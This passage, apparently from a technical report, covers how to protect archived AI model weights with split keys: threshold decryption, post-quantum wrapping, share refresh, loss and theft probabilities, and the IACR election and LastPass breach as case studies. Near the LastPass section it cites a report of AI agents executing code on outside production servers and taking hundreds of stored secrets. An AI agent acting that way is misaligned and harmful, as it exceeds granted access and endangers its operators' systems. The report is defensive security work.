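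Either way, the data key and the weights are unencrypted on the restoring machine, and an attacker who controls it can steal that checkpoint. The data key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on paper, and anyone who keeps it after a rehearsal can later open any stored copy of the same checkpoint without asking the custodians. Re-encrypting the checkpoint under a new data key helps only if the developer also finds and deletes the old copies. Rehearsing on the least valuable checkpoint in the archive is simpler and tests the procedure about as well.

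### Splitting each data key instead

A developer can also seal checkpoints without a shared wrapping key. Each custodian creates an ordinary key pair and keeps the private key. For each checkpoint, the backup program splits the data key with Shamir's scheme, encrypts each share under a different custodian's public key, and stores all the encrypted shares with the files. To open the checkpoint, a quorum of custodians decrypt their shares and send them to the restoring machine, which recombines them into that checkpoint's data key.

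| | Recombine the wrapping key | Threshold decryption | Split each data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed on the restoring machine | Every checkpoint under the key | One checkpoint | One checkpoint |
| Long-lived key that opens everything | Whole at creation and at each opening | Never whole, with distributed key generation | None exists |
| Replacing a custodian | New shares of one key | New shares of one key | New shares for every checkpoint |
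| Software needed | Ordinary encryption and Shamir's scheme | Specialized | Ordinary encryption and Shamir's scheme |

Splitting each data key gives the main benefit of threshold decryption with much simpler tools. But when a custodian leaves, the remaining ones have to open the data keys of all 40 checkpoints to split them again. This is much easier with a single wrapping key, because the custodians can replace all of its shares with new ones, which is called share refresh. Splitting each data key therefore seems better for an archive of a few dozen checkpoints with stable custodians, while threshold decryption seems better for one with thousands.

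If a developer must recombine a wrapping key, the custodians can at least do it on a small offline computer that only unwraps the data key, then carry the data key to the restoring machine. The restoring machine is large, runs a lot of software and handles terabytes of data, so it is a worse place for the wrapping key, which is the more valuable of the two.

### Ciphertext stolen today

A thief who copies an encrypted archive today can keep it until someone breaks the encryption. AES with 256-bit keys is expected to resist quantum computers, but a large enough quantum computer could calculate an ElGamal private key from the public key. The thief could then unwrap the data keys in the stolen archive without any custodian's help. Shamir's guarantee doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack doesn't require any shares.

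Replacing the wrapping later does not protect copies already stolen. NIST, the U.S. standards institute, has proposed deprecating the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035, according to a presentation by NIST's Regenscheid (2026). Symmetric encryption of adequate strength stays approved, so the weak layer of an archive is the wrapping on its data key.

Because old weights lose value, a suitable quantum computer would mostly endanger models with a dangerous skill that open models still lack when it arrives and, if the developer is still sealing with the old public key, the newest checkpoints in the archive at that time. But the precaution adds little to the archive's size. ML-KEM, NIST's main replacement, lets a program use a public key to produce a fresh secret, which then encrypts the data key. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted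 Key Management* (2026), a design for small businesses' cloud data, uses the strongest version in this way and puts the public key and ciphertext at about 1,568 bytes each. Wrapping shares of 40 data keys for five custodians would add roughly 0.3 megabytes.

A developer who recombines a wrapping key, or who splits each data key, can switch to ML-KEM today because custodians use it in its ordinary form. A draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, recommends using ML-KEM inside HPKE, an existing framework that handles the remaining steps of encrypting a message to a public key.

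Threshold decryption with ML-KEM is much harder. After decrypting, the machine encrypts the result again and returns a random value if this doesn't match the ciphertext it received (*Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*, 2026). This check stops attackers from learning about the key by submitting malformed ciphertexts. In a threshold version, the custodians would have to re-encrypt jointly without any of them seeing the message, and the hash functions involved are slow to compute that way. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, therefore concentrate on the simpler encryption scheme inside ML-KEM and consider threshold versions of complete standardized key-exchange schemes "likely impractical".

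*Amber* (Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem. It uses the same family of mathematics as ML-KEM but re-encrypts only after the partial results have been combined, when re-encryption no longer involves any secret share. One variant supports up to 64 custodians and identifies any who send a false result. The other supports 1,024 or more but cannot identify them. The first variant would better suit an archive with five custodians.

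Amber is not ready for an archive, however. It assumes that a trusted party creates the key, so the key exists whole at least once, though the designers think generating it in a distributed way is plausible. Each opening also requires custodians to exchange three rounds of messages, which is awkward if they keep their shares on disconnected devices. ElGamal needs only one message from each custodian. In January 2026 the team had no open-source implementation and listed two patent families that may apply.

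The related *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) cuts the ciphertext for a quorum of 32 from 540 kibibytes to just under 30. Either size is negligible next to terabytes of weights, so an archive gains little from the improvement. According to a note on the paper, the original parameters did not reach the claimed level of security and were later revised, which is a reason to be patient with a young scheme. The scheme is designed for 2^45 decryption requests, about 35 trillion, while an archive opened twice a year would make 200 in a century. A scheme for so few openings might be simpler, but none of these papers proposes one.

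Until such schemes mature, a developer could wrap each data key twice, first with threshold ElGamal and then with an ML-KEM key whose shares the custodians recombine. A thief with a quantum computer would still need the ML-KEM key, and an attacker who copied the ML-KEM key from the restoring machine would still need the quorum to open the ElGamal layer. Brandão and Peralta note that the 2035 deadline does not rule out such hybrids, in which either method alone keeps the whole secure. However, every custodian would have to keep two shares.

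### NIST's call and usable software

NIST has no standard for threshold decryption. In January 2026 it invited teams to submit threshold schemes, with specifications, open-source code and test results, as reference material for possible later recommendations. Its original schedule called for complete submissions by October 19, 2026, and a first report around 2027. NIST now says it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of preview talks, which ran from September 30 to October 13.

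Teams have filed 60 preview papers over three rounds. Most concern digital signatures, which cryptocurrency companies need, and only seven list public-key encryption or decryption. Those seven include Amber, Adamas, Holocron and THQC. THQC is a threshold version of HQC, which NIST has chosen to standardize alongside ML-KEM. HQC rests on different mathematics, so it would be a useful fallback if someone broke ML-KEM. The first dedicated protocol for joint HQC decryption appeared only in May 2026, in the preprint *Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption* (Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues, 2026). Another entry, TORTL DKG, covers distributed key generation for both elliptic curves and the ML-KEM family. Patents may apply to Amber, Holocron and TORTL, according to their teams.

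The election packages Belenios, Verificatum and ElectionGuard include working open-source code for threshold decryption and distributed key generation. They use ElGamal encryption, which a quantum computer would break, and engineers would have to adapt their ballot-handling code to wrap data keys. Developers have more choice of software for recombining shares, since HashiCorp's Vault and other products already use Shamir's scheme.

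*How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting an archive's needs. The paper deals with keys that a cryptocurrency exchange uses once a year. Each custodian has an online part and an offline part, and the offline part stays untouched while users make backups, much as custodians stay away while a checkpoint is sealed. With a quorum of 67 out of 100, creating a backup took ten seconds and recovery took less than two milliseconds. But the system produces signatures and does not decrypt anything, so an AI developer could borrow the design but would need a different protocol.

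### Deleting by destroying shares

A developer may want to permanently delete a model, for example because it turned out to have a dangerous capability. Deleting files is unreliable when there are copies in several buildings, on old tapes and perhaps in a thief's hands. The custodians can make all the encrypted copies unreadable at once by destroying enough shares that fewer than the threshold t remain. In a 3-of-5 scheme, they must destroy at least three.

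Destroying the shares puts the weights out of reach only if there is no other way to recover them. Every copy of the shares must be destroyed, including those in safes and those held by former custodians. Shares that a refresh has replaced must also be destroyed, because a quorum of old shares from the same set can still reconstruct the key. Nobody may have kept the private key from the ceremony or an opening, or the data key from a rehearsal, and no plaintext copy of the weights may remain on a research machine. Distributed key generation and threshold decryption make it much easier to ensure that nobody kept the private key, because no machine ever held the whole key.

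Destroying enough shares of a wrapping key makes every checkpoint under it unreadable. To delete only one of 40 checkpoints, the developer would have to find every copy of its files and destroy the wrapped data key stored with each. A developer who expects to delete some models and keep others for decades should put them under separate wrapping keys from the start.

The encrypted files still exist after the deletion, so the model stays unrecoverable only as long as the encryption holds. If the archive wrapped its data keys with ElGamal, a thief with an old copy could use a future quantum computer to recover a model that the custodians believed they had destroyed.

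## How many shares should there be, and how are they kept working for years?

Losing too many shares by accident deletes an archived model as surely as destroying them on purpose. With n shares and a threshold of t, the archive can survive the loss of n − t shares, and a thief has to steal t. Raising t makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. Raising n while keeping t the same does the opposite, because it adds spare shares but also more places to steal from.

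### Calculating the two risks

Suppose that over the archive's life each custodian loses their share with probability q, independently of the others. The copy becomes unreadable when fewer than t shares remain, which happens when custodians lose at least n − t + 1 of them:

P(unreadable) = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), for k from n − t + 1 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k custodians out of n. A thief who compromises each custodian with probability p needs t of them:

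P(theft) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from t to n

In a 3-of-5 scheme where each share has a 10% chance (q) of being lost, the archive becomes unreadable if custodians lose three, four or five shares. The probabilities of those outcomes are 10 × 0.001 × 0.81, 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 and 0.00001, which add up to 0.00856, or 0.86%. The table uses 10% for losing a share and 5% for compromising a custodian. Both figures are invented, because AI developers have published nothing about how often their custodians fail.

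| Scheme | Chance that the copy becomes unreadable | Chance that a thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-4 | 0.01% | 18.5% |
| 2-of-4 | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |

The 1-of-4 scheme is by far the easiest to steal from, because it amounts to giving four people the same key. With the 3-of-3 scheme, there is more than a one-in-four chance that someone's carelessness makes the archive unrecoverable.

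Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces both the risk of losing the key and the risk of having it stolen, and 4-of-7 reduces them further. This works when the threshold is a bare majority and each custodian is more likely than not to keep their share and to resist a thief. However, the developer has to find, train and keep track of more people. For a few dozen checkpoints, 3-of-5 seems a reasonable choice, because its remaining risks are smaller than the risks the formulas don't cover.

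### Custodians who fail together

The formulas assume that what happens to one custodian is unrelated to what happens to another. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the archive's life that a single break-in yields every share, for example because one administrator can read all the custodians' laptops. The chance of theft then rises from 0.12% to 1.1% for the 3-of-5 scheme and from 0.02% to 1.0% for 4-of-7, so the two extra custodians add almost no protection. Taking the laptops out of that administrator's control would remove about nine-tenths of the 3-of-5 scheme's risk.

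If three of the five shares are in safes at headquarters, a burglar there can collect a quorum, and a fire there leaves only two shares, too few to recover the key. To prevent both outcomes in a t-of-n scheme, the developer should keep no more than t − 1 or n − t shares in any one place, whichever is smaller. For 3-of-5 the limit is two shares, so the developer needs at least three places. For 2-of-4 it is one share, which requires four places. For 3-of-3 it is zero, so no arrangement survives the loss of a place that holds a share. The same limit applies to the shares on devices that one administrator can read or erase, and to the shares on any one model of smart card, since the model might have a fault.

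Elections show how easily custodians come to depend on one another. Benaloh and colleagues describe the 2022 general election in Franklin County, Idaho, where ordinary citizens held shares of the key that decrypted the votes. They used devices and software that somebody else had chosen and set up. Each device needed its custodian's fingerprint, but the election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices. In case a device failed, officials also exported the keys to thumb drives and put them in the same safe. The scheme already tolerated missing shares, so the thumb drives duplicated that protection and could have let whoever controlled the safe bypass the fingerprint check. The election had only 113 ballots, and a county of that size may not have had the staff to do better.

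Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for Swiss elections, took more care over its machines. It holds four keys on four sets of equipment, each with a different operating system (Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows), so that one software flaw is less likely to expose all four keys. Three of the four systems are versions of Linux and have much of their code in common. That matters less in the Swiss system, which needs every key, than it would in a 3-of-4 archive, where a single Linux flaw might expose enough shares to recover the key. Several expert teams look after the equipment, but they all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority.

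An AI developer whose custodians are all employees has a similar weakness. If the company goes bankrupt or lays off its security team, several custodians may leave in the same month, before anybody can replace them. Placing one or two shares with outsiders, such as a law firm or a bank, protects against this and makes it harder for colleagues to collude.

### The election that nobody could count

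In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which organizes the main academic conferences on cryptography, lost access to its own data because it had chosen a 3-of-3 scheme. According to IACR's election page, members were to elect three directors and four officers using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts votes in the voter's browser. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, acted as trustees, the election term for custodians.

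Each trustee held a private key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result. The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read votes or learn the outcome early. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

Voting ran from October 17 to November 16. Two of the three trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption. On November 21 the association announced that the third had "irretrievably lost their private key". Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reposted the announcement to a cryptography mailing list. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) identified the third trustee as Yung. All the encrypted votes still existed, but nobody could obtain the result.

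How Yung lost the key is unclear. Ben Adida, who created Helios, guessed that the key, a computer file, had been "misplaced or mistakenly deleted", according to a second-hand account in Rude Vulture's *A cryptography research body held an election*. Adida also said that such errors had been rare in the association's use of Helios. One case can't show whether 10% is a realistic loss rate, but the trustees had to keep their keys for only about a month, while an archive's custodians must keep theirs for years.

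The association canceled the result and scheduled a new vote from November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and voters. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also promised a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees.

The podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) says that the version of Helios used in the election had no option for such a threshold, although other voting systems do. Trustees can get the same effect without changing the software if each gives a copy of their key to a neighbor, as in the method for three people around a table. The association did not specify in its statement which method it would use.

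In the table's terms, the change cuts the chance of losing the result from 27% to 2.8% but raises the chance of theft from about 0.01% to 0.7%. Commenters on the Schneier on Security post noticed that any two trustees can now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One proposed a 3-of-5 scheme, which would have been better on both counts, since two trustees still couldn't read the votes and the election would survive two lost keys. But the association would have needed two more trustees.

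The association could hold the vote again, though that took another month. A developer that loses the key to a retired model has no equivalent remedy. If it still had the original data, it could train a new model on it, which might cost tens of millions of dollars. Training begins from random numbers, and small differences in the order of calculations add up, so the new model would probably perform about as well but have different weights. Researchers who wanted to study how the original behaved, or the historians to whom Altman promised GPT-4, would have a different model. A 3-of-3 scheme is therefore a poor choice for a retired model, even though it looks the safest against theft.

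Losing the key to a recovery copy is much less serious if somebody notices in time, because the developer still has the served weights and can seal them again under a new key.

### When a custodian leaves

An archive that lasts ten years will outlast most of its custodians' jobs. If each of five custodians has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and the developer replaces each one, the archive will see on average between seven and eight departures in ten years, with the third after four years. If departing custodians hand their shares to their successors, any of them may have kept a copy, and in a 3-of-5 scheme three former employees could then open the archive if they also obtained the encrypted files. Kacsmar and colleagues point out that Shamir's original scheme has no way to revoke a share, so a custodian who has been fired can still take part in a recovery.

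Share refresh provides one. The custodians add a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, so every share changes while the key stays the same. In the toy ElGamal example, where shares wrap around at 11, the three custodians held 10, 2 and 5, which are points on the line 7 + 3x, and the private key was 7. Suppose that the refresh line is 5x:

| | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
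| Custodian 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Custodian 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Custodian 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 8x, whose value at zero is still 7. Shares 1 and 2 are now 4 and 1, so the slope is 1 − 4 = −3, which equals 8 modulo 11, and the value at zero is 4 − 8 = −4, which equals 7.

If the third custodian is leaving, the others don't send the update of 4, so that custodian still has the old share, 5. Combining it with the second custodian's new share, 1, gives a slope of 4 and a value at zero of 1 − 2 × 4 = −7, or 4 modulo 11, which is the wrong key. Every possible key has an old line and a new line that fit these two shares, so together the shares reveal nothing about the key.

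Two old shares still give the secret, however. The old shares 2 and 5 have a slope of 3, and 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. If the second custodian leaves the old share in a drawer, the departed custodian needs only that piece of paper to recover the secret. Refresh works only if the remaining custodians destroy their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have.

Custodians must destroy the updates too. In a 2-of-3 scheme the refresh line passes through zero, so anyone who learns one update knows the whole line. A thief who knows that the slope is 5 can add 3 × 5 = 15, which wraps around to 4, to the leaver's old 5 and get 9, a valid new share. With larger quorums a single update reveals less, but whoever drew the refresh polynomial still knows all of it. The version that Kacsmar and colleagues programmed lets any one custodian draw the polynomial and send the updates to the others.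 In the older protocol they adapted, every custodian contributes a polynomial and the shares are refreshed with the sum, which no single person knows in a 3-of-5 scheme. The newer version suits custodians who are rarely available at the same time, but its security depends on whoever draws the polynomial erasing it.

After the refresh, a 2-of-3 archive has only two working shares, so losing either one would be fatal. The developer should add a replacement at once. Benaloh and colleagues list adding a holder as a standard operation, and for a line the arithmetic is short. The share for a new custodian 4 is

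f(4) = 3 × f(2) − 2 × f(1)

which with the new shares is 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −5, or 6. If custodians 1 and 2 sent the newcomer these two terms, the newcomer could work out both of their shares. They therefore agree on a random number, say 6. Custodian 1 adds it to their term and sends −8 + 6 = −2, or 9. Custodian 2 subtracts it and sends 3 − 6 = −3, or 8. The newcomer adds 9 and 8 to get 17, which leaves 6, without learning either custodian's share. Nobody assembles the private key at any point, and the public key and the encrypted files stay as they were.

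A departing custodian's share works until the next refresh, so the custodians should refresh the shares on the day of departure. If they refresh only once a year, a compromised share remains valid for six months on average. Once t old shares are compromised, refreshing no longer helps. The developer then has to create a new wrapping key and re-encrypt every data key, and even that does not protect backup copies already stolen.

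Yearly refreshes help against outside thieves as well, because a thief has to collect a quorum between two refreshes. If the 5% chance of compromise is spread evenly over ten years, a yearly refresh reduces the 3-of-5 theft risk from 0.12% to about 0.001%. This assumes that the thief copies a share once and then loses access. It doesn't apply to a bribed custodian, who receives every new share too.

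### Checking shares

A custodian who misses a refresh is left with a share that no longer works, just like a custodian the others have excluded, and people may not notice this until they attempt a recovery. In Kacsmar and colleagues' scheme, an offline custodian can apply the update later, but someone has to make sure this happens.

A damaged or outdated share also causes no visible error when custodians combine it with others. The arithmetic above produced 4 instead of 7, with no indication of whose share was wrong. Spare shares can help custodians find the bad one. If the threshold is two and four custodians bring shares, they can identify a single bad share because the other three lie on the same line.

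It is better to catch the problem years earlier, and custodians can do so without revealing their shares. They publish 2 raised to each of the two numbers that define the current line, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For the line 7 + 8x, they publish 13 (from 2^7) and 3 (from 2^8). The custodian of share 2, whose current value is 1, computes 2^1 = 2 and compares it with 13 × 3^2 = 117, which also leaves 2 when divided by 23. A custodian still holding the old value, 2, would get 2^2 = 4 and see that it doesn't match.

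Custodians can detect a faulty refresh in the same example. A valid refresh line has the value 0 at zero, so its first published number must be 2^0 = 1. If someone used a line starting at 5 instead, the key would change from 7 to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, and the archive would become unreadable once the custodians destroyed their old shares. They should therefore check the published number before applying an update, and check their new share before destroying the old one.

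Regular checks improve the odds a great deal, but only if the scheme has spare shares. Suppose that the 10% loss rate is spread evenly over ten years, and that once a year the custodians check every share and replace any that are missing:

| Scheme | Unreadable after ten years, no checks | Unreadable after ten years, yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.33% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.01% |

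Checking the shares does not help the 3-of-3 scheme, because losing any one share makes the key unrecoverable. In the other two schemes, the remaining custodians can replace a lost share as long as they still have a quorum.

Garg and colleagues built a way to keep assuring users that custodians still hold their keys, which they considered critical because the keys are so rarely used. An archive's custodians might also go years without using their shares. Such a check shows that a share is intact and its custodian can reach it, but a restore rehearsal is needed to show that the custodians can open a checkpoint together.

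### Gathering a quorum in an emergency

When a fire destroys a data center, engineers need the recovery copy immediately, perhaps in the middle of the night. There is little public evidence on how long gathering a quorum then takes. The computation takes a tiny fraction of a second, as in the system Garg and colleagues built, so almost all of the delay comes from finding people.

The same kind of calculation gives a rough estimate of how often a quorum will be ready within an hour. If each custodian has a 60% chance of responding in that time, a 3-of-5 quorum is ready 68% of the time, a 2-of-3 quorum 65%, a 2-of-5 quorum 91%, and a 3-of-3 quorum 22%.

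These figures assume that custodians can act remotely. Threshold ElGamal allows this because each custodian sends only a single message. If custodians must meet in person or retrieve their shares from bank vaults, the delay could be a day or more. Kacsmar and colleagues warn that an in-person rule can make the secret unavailable when a border separates the participants. A developer who spreads custodians across countries to protect against fire and theft should therefore let them work remotely in an emergency.

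The disaster itself may delay the custodians. If the company's login system, chat service and phone directory ran in the data center that burned down, custodians may be unable to receive the request or check who sent it. They need each other's phone numbers on paper, and a copy of the decryption software that works without the lost site.

A quorum that gathers within two hours may not delay the recovery at all. Reading a model the size of Kimi K3 from a hard drive takes longer than that, and engineers also have to prepare machines to run it. They can do both while someone calls the custodians.

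A developer can also put recovery copies under a separate wrapping key with a lower threshold, such as 2-of-5. With the earlier figures, this raises the risk of theft from 0.12% to 2.3%. The added risk is easier to accept for a recovery copy than for a retired model, because a thief could also take the same weights from the machines that serve them. The developer can usually wait a week for the custodians of a retired model, so it can keep that model's key at 3-of-5 and store the shares far apart.

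## Which thefts and insider acts does a quorum stop, and which does it not?

The number of shares and the threshold determine how hard it is to collect a quorum, but a thief needs a quorum only if there is no easier way to get the weights. Whether a quorum stops a particular theft depends on what the thief already has and what they still need. In an example archive, a backup program seals each checkpoint with a public wrapping key. Five people in different places hold shares of the private key, and any three of them can open a checkpoint by threshold decryption.

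### Attackers with the files but too few shares

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | What is missing | Would a single key have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen tape or drive | Encrypted weights and wrapped data keys | Three shares | Yes, if it was stored elsewhere |
| Hacker with stolen storage credentials | The same, for every checkpoint in the account | Three shares | Yes, if the developer encrypted the files before uploading them |
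| Lone backup administrator | Every encrypted file and control of the backup program | Three shares, for checkpoints already sealed | Not if the administrator could use it |
| Hacker on one custodian's computer | One share | Two more shares | Not if it was on that computer |
| Departing employee who kept a share | One share and perhaps a copy of the files | Two more shares from the same set | Not if the employee had kept the key |
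| Software agent with one administrator's permissions | Everything the administrator can reach | Three shares, if all of them are out of the administrator's reach | Not if the administrator could use it |

Ordinary encryption already protects a stolen tape if the key wasn't stored with it, so tape theft is a weak reason to use a quorum. Many cloud storage services also encrypt files, which protects against someone who steals disks from the provider's building. But these services decrypt files for any caller with the right permission, so a hacker who steals the developer's storage credentials, the access keys that let a program read the account, receives readable files. The developer can prevent this without a quorum by encrypting the weights before uploading them.

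The quorum starts to matter when the thief is the backup administrator. With a single key, the person who can restore backups is usually the person who runs them, so one employee can reach both the files and the key. With a 3-of-5 split, the administrator could take home a copy of the whole archive but could not read any of it without three custodians, or two others if the administrator is also a custodian. The split protects only checkpoints that have already been sealed.

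Refreshing the shares on the day a custodian leaves makes their old share useless. But a former custodian who attended rehearsals still knows where the files are, who the other custodians are and how they normally receive requests, which is enough to write them a convincing false request.

Engineers also let AI agents run commands with the engineers' own permissions, and an agent may misuse those permissions because an attacker has hijacked it or because it does a task in a way nobody intended. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models executed code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets (usually passwords and keys). If one of those secrets had been the whole wrapping key of an archive,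 the agents could have decrypted any checkpoint whose files they could reach. One share of a split key would not have let them do this, but three shares in the same store would have.

An AI agent can search every folder its permissions allow, so a developer can't rely on hiding a share in an obscure place. A share is much safer if using it takes a physical act, such as inserting a smart card and typing a PIN on the reader's own keypad. Some developers may want an automated system to act as a custodian and approve requests that match a schedule, but an agent might be able to change the schedule. A 3-of-5 scheme should have at most two automated custodians, so that every opening requires at least one person.

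### How LastPass lost its backups

In 2022, attackers stole backups from the password manager company LastPass, including customers' vaults, the encrypted files that hold their passwords. The most detailed public account of the theft is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's British subsidiary £1,228,283. The stolen files held customer data, but they resembled a recovery copy of model weights because LastPass ran its live service from physical data centers and used Amazon's cloud storage only for backups.

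To read the backups, an attacker needed three things:

| Item | Where LastPass kept it |
|---|---|
| The backup key, in encrypted form | A source code repository |
| The key that decrypts the backup key | The work vaults of four senior engineers |
| An access key for the storage account | Outside the repositories, in at least one of the same four vaults |

In August 2022, an attacker took over a LastPass developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with the encrypted backup key. (The ICO had no evidence of whether one attacker or several carried out the theft.) An automatic alert exposed the intrusion on August 11. LastPass rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the storage access keys between August 16 and 18. It believed the backup key was still safe because the key that decrypts it was in the four engineers' vaults.

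*LastPass breach update* (2023), a blog post on the company's disclosures, explains that the attackers learned during the first intrusion that only four engineers held the keys, and so targeted one of them. On August 12 they broke into that engineer's home computer through a known flaw in an outdated media program and captured the master password by recording keystrokes. LastPass let employees open their work vaults from personal computers and use one master password for both work and private vaults.

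On August 20 the attackers exported the contents of the engineer's work vault. LastPass had finished replacing the storage access keys two days earlier, so the attackers got the new keys. According to the ICO, they copied the backups between August 19 and September 22.

*P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, gives a narrower window. It quotes a LastPass notice that the attackers copied five database backups between September 8 and 22. The oldest was dated August 20, so nobody could have copied any of them on August 19, and the longer window probably includes other files.

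Amazon's monitoring raised another alert on October 15. It went to a mailing list whose recipients, all but one, worked for LastPass's sister company, and the two companies were unsure who should respond. LastPass's security team learned of the alert on November 2, 82 days after the break-in on the home computer.

These dates weaken RAND's argument that the size of model weights protects them. A thief with 34 days could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 at about half a megabyte a second, roughly the traffic of one high-definition video stream. Size helps the defender only if someone is watching the traffic and responds.

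### What a 2-of-4 split would have changed

Suppose each of the four engineers had held one share of the key that decrypts the backup key, with any two shares enough to use it. On August 20 the attackers would have had the encrypted backup key, access to the storage account and one share. They could not have read any of the backups without breaking into a second engineer's vault.

Gareth Downs, a data privacy consultant, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that giving the key to so few people "creates a small, high-value target set". Giving all four engineers the same key was also a problem, because the attackers had to compromise only the worst-protected computer. With a 2-of-4 split, they would have had to compromise two computers.

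Getting a second share may not have been much harder. With the 5% chance of compromise per custodian assumed earlier, attackers who already had one share would have had about a 14% chance of getting another from the remaining three engineers. But these attackers were skilled, had weeks before anyone noticed them, and faced four engineers who worked under the same lax rules about home computers. If they had a 30% chance against each of the other three, they would have obtained a second share about 66% of the time. A threshold of three would have cut their chance of reaching the quorum to about 22%. Refreshing the shares in mid-August would not have helped, because the attackers were still on the engineer's computer and would have read the new share.

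The protection from splitting the key would also have depended on where the engineers kept their shares. According to the company's own account, as reported in Comeau's *LastPass Hack* (2023), the decryption keys were in shared folders in its password manager. If the engineers had put all four shares in one shared folder, the attackers would have taken them all from one vault.

LastPass also told customers that the platform coordinating the backups held a second copy of the keys. The backups used symmetric encryption, so any program that wrote them needed a key that could also decrypt them. Splitting only the engineers' copy would have left the platform's copy intact. LastPass described the platform as segregated and secured, and the attackers apparently didn't need to try it, but it would have been the obvious next target if they had found nothing in the engineers' vaults. A public wrapping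 key avoids this problem because the platform can write backups without storing a key that decrypts them.

LastPass's arrangement resembled a split in some ways, because the company stored the encrypted backup key apart from the key that decrypts it. But two of the three items an attacker needed were in the same engineer's vault. The third was on systems that a software developer could read, and once the attackers had it, they needed only that engineer's password to get into the backups. Protection depends on how many people an attacker has to defeat, and spreading the pieces over more systems doesn't necessarily raise that number.

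A real split key also failed in the same theft. Some business customers let employees open their vaults with their company login, and LastPass's software derived the key to each of these vaults from two fragments. LastPass first told customers that the stolen backups contained neither fragment, but later admitted that they contained one, in a database that the attackers had the keys to decrypt. The other fragment was the same for every employee of a customer company, and *LastPass breach update* cites Chaim Sanders's finding that any employee could easily extract it. An attacker with the backups therefore needed to compromise only one employee to open the whole company's vaults. A weights archive would have the same weakness if one share were stored with the encrypted files and the whole engineering team had the other.

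### Keys that LastPass never held

Most customers' passwords had a further layer of protection, because the customer's own device encrypts them with a key derived from the master password, which LastPass never receives. When the attackers decrypted the backups, they could read names, email addresses and the addresses of saved websites, but these passwords were still encrypted. The stolen backups contained the vaults of about 1.2 million people in Britain, and the ICO found no evidence that the attackers had read the passwords in them.

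That finding doesn't rule out later decryption, which would leave no trace on LastPass's systems. Taylor Monahan of the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask investigated a series of thefts in 2023 and concluded that nearly every victim had once stored the secret phrase for their cryptocurrency in LastPass, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. The thieves probably guessed weak master passwords. LastPass slows guessing by repeating a calculation for each guess, 100,100 times by default, but it did so only once for some old accounts. MIT warned its users that changing the master password would not protect a vault that had already been stolen.

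A random 32-byte data key is far too long to guess, so a thief cannot decrypt the weights that way. But if a custodian keeps a share in a file protected only by a password, a thief who copies the file can try passwords for years. A smart card can limit guessing by locking itself after a few wrong PINs.

No customer can hold the inner key to an archive of weights, because the developer has to be able to open it. The closest equivalent is to give outsiders enough shares that employees hold fewer than the threshold. If opening the archive takes three of five shares, and the company keeps two and gives one each to a law firm, a bank and a university, then an attacker who takes over every computer at the company still can't open it. The three outsiders could open it without the company if they also had the encrypted files, so the developer should not store the files with any of them.

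### Copies outside the custodians' control

A quorum doesn't protect weights that are being served, a checkpoint that a thief copies from the training machines before the backup program encrypts it, or an unencrypted copy that nobody recorded.

Unrecorded copies are probably common. Researchers copy weights to run experiments, convert them to another file format or make a quantized version, which stores each number with fewer bits and takes up much less space. Suppose 20 people had such a copy during a model's development, and each had a 1% chance of forgetting to delete it. The chance that at least one copy remains is 18%. If a thief has a 10% chance of finding it, the risk of theft is about 1.8%, or 15 times the 0.12% estimated earlier for a 3-of-5 quorum. The figures are invented, but they suggest that searching for leftover copies when a model is retired would reduce the risk of theft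 more than adding a sixth custodian.

The weights are also exposed on the restoring machine, where they are unencrypted, and an attacker may be able to cause a restore. Someone who destroys the working copy of a served model forces the developer to open the recovery copy while custodians are in a hurry and engineers are setting up machines they may not have checked. Developers can prepare by choosing and securing the restoring machine in advance and following the same steps in an emergency as in a rehearsal.

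### Colluding and coerced custodians

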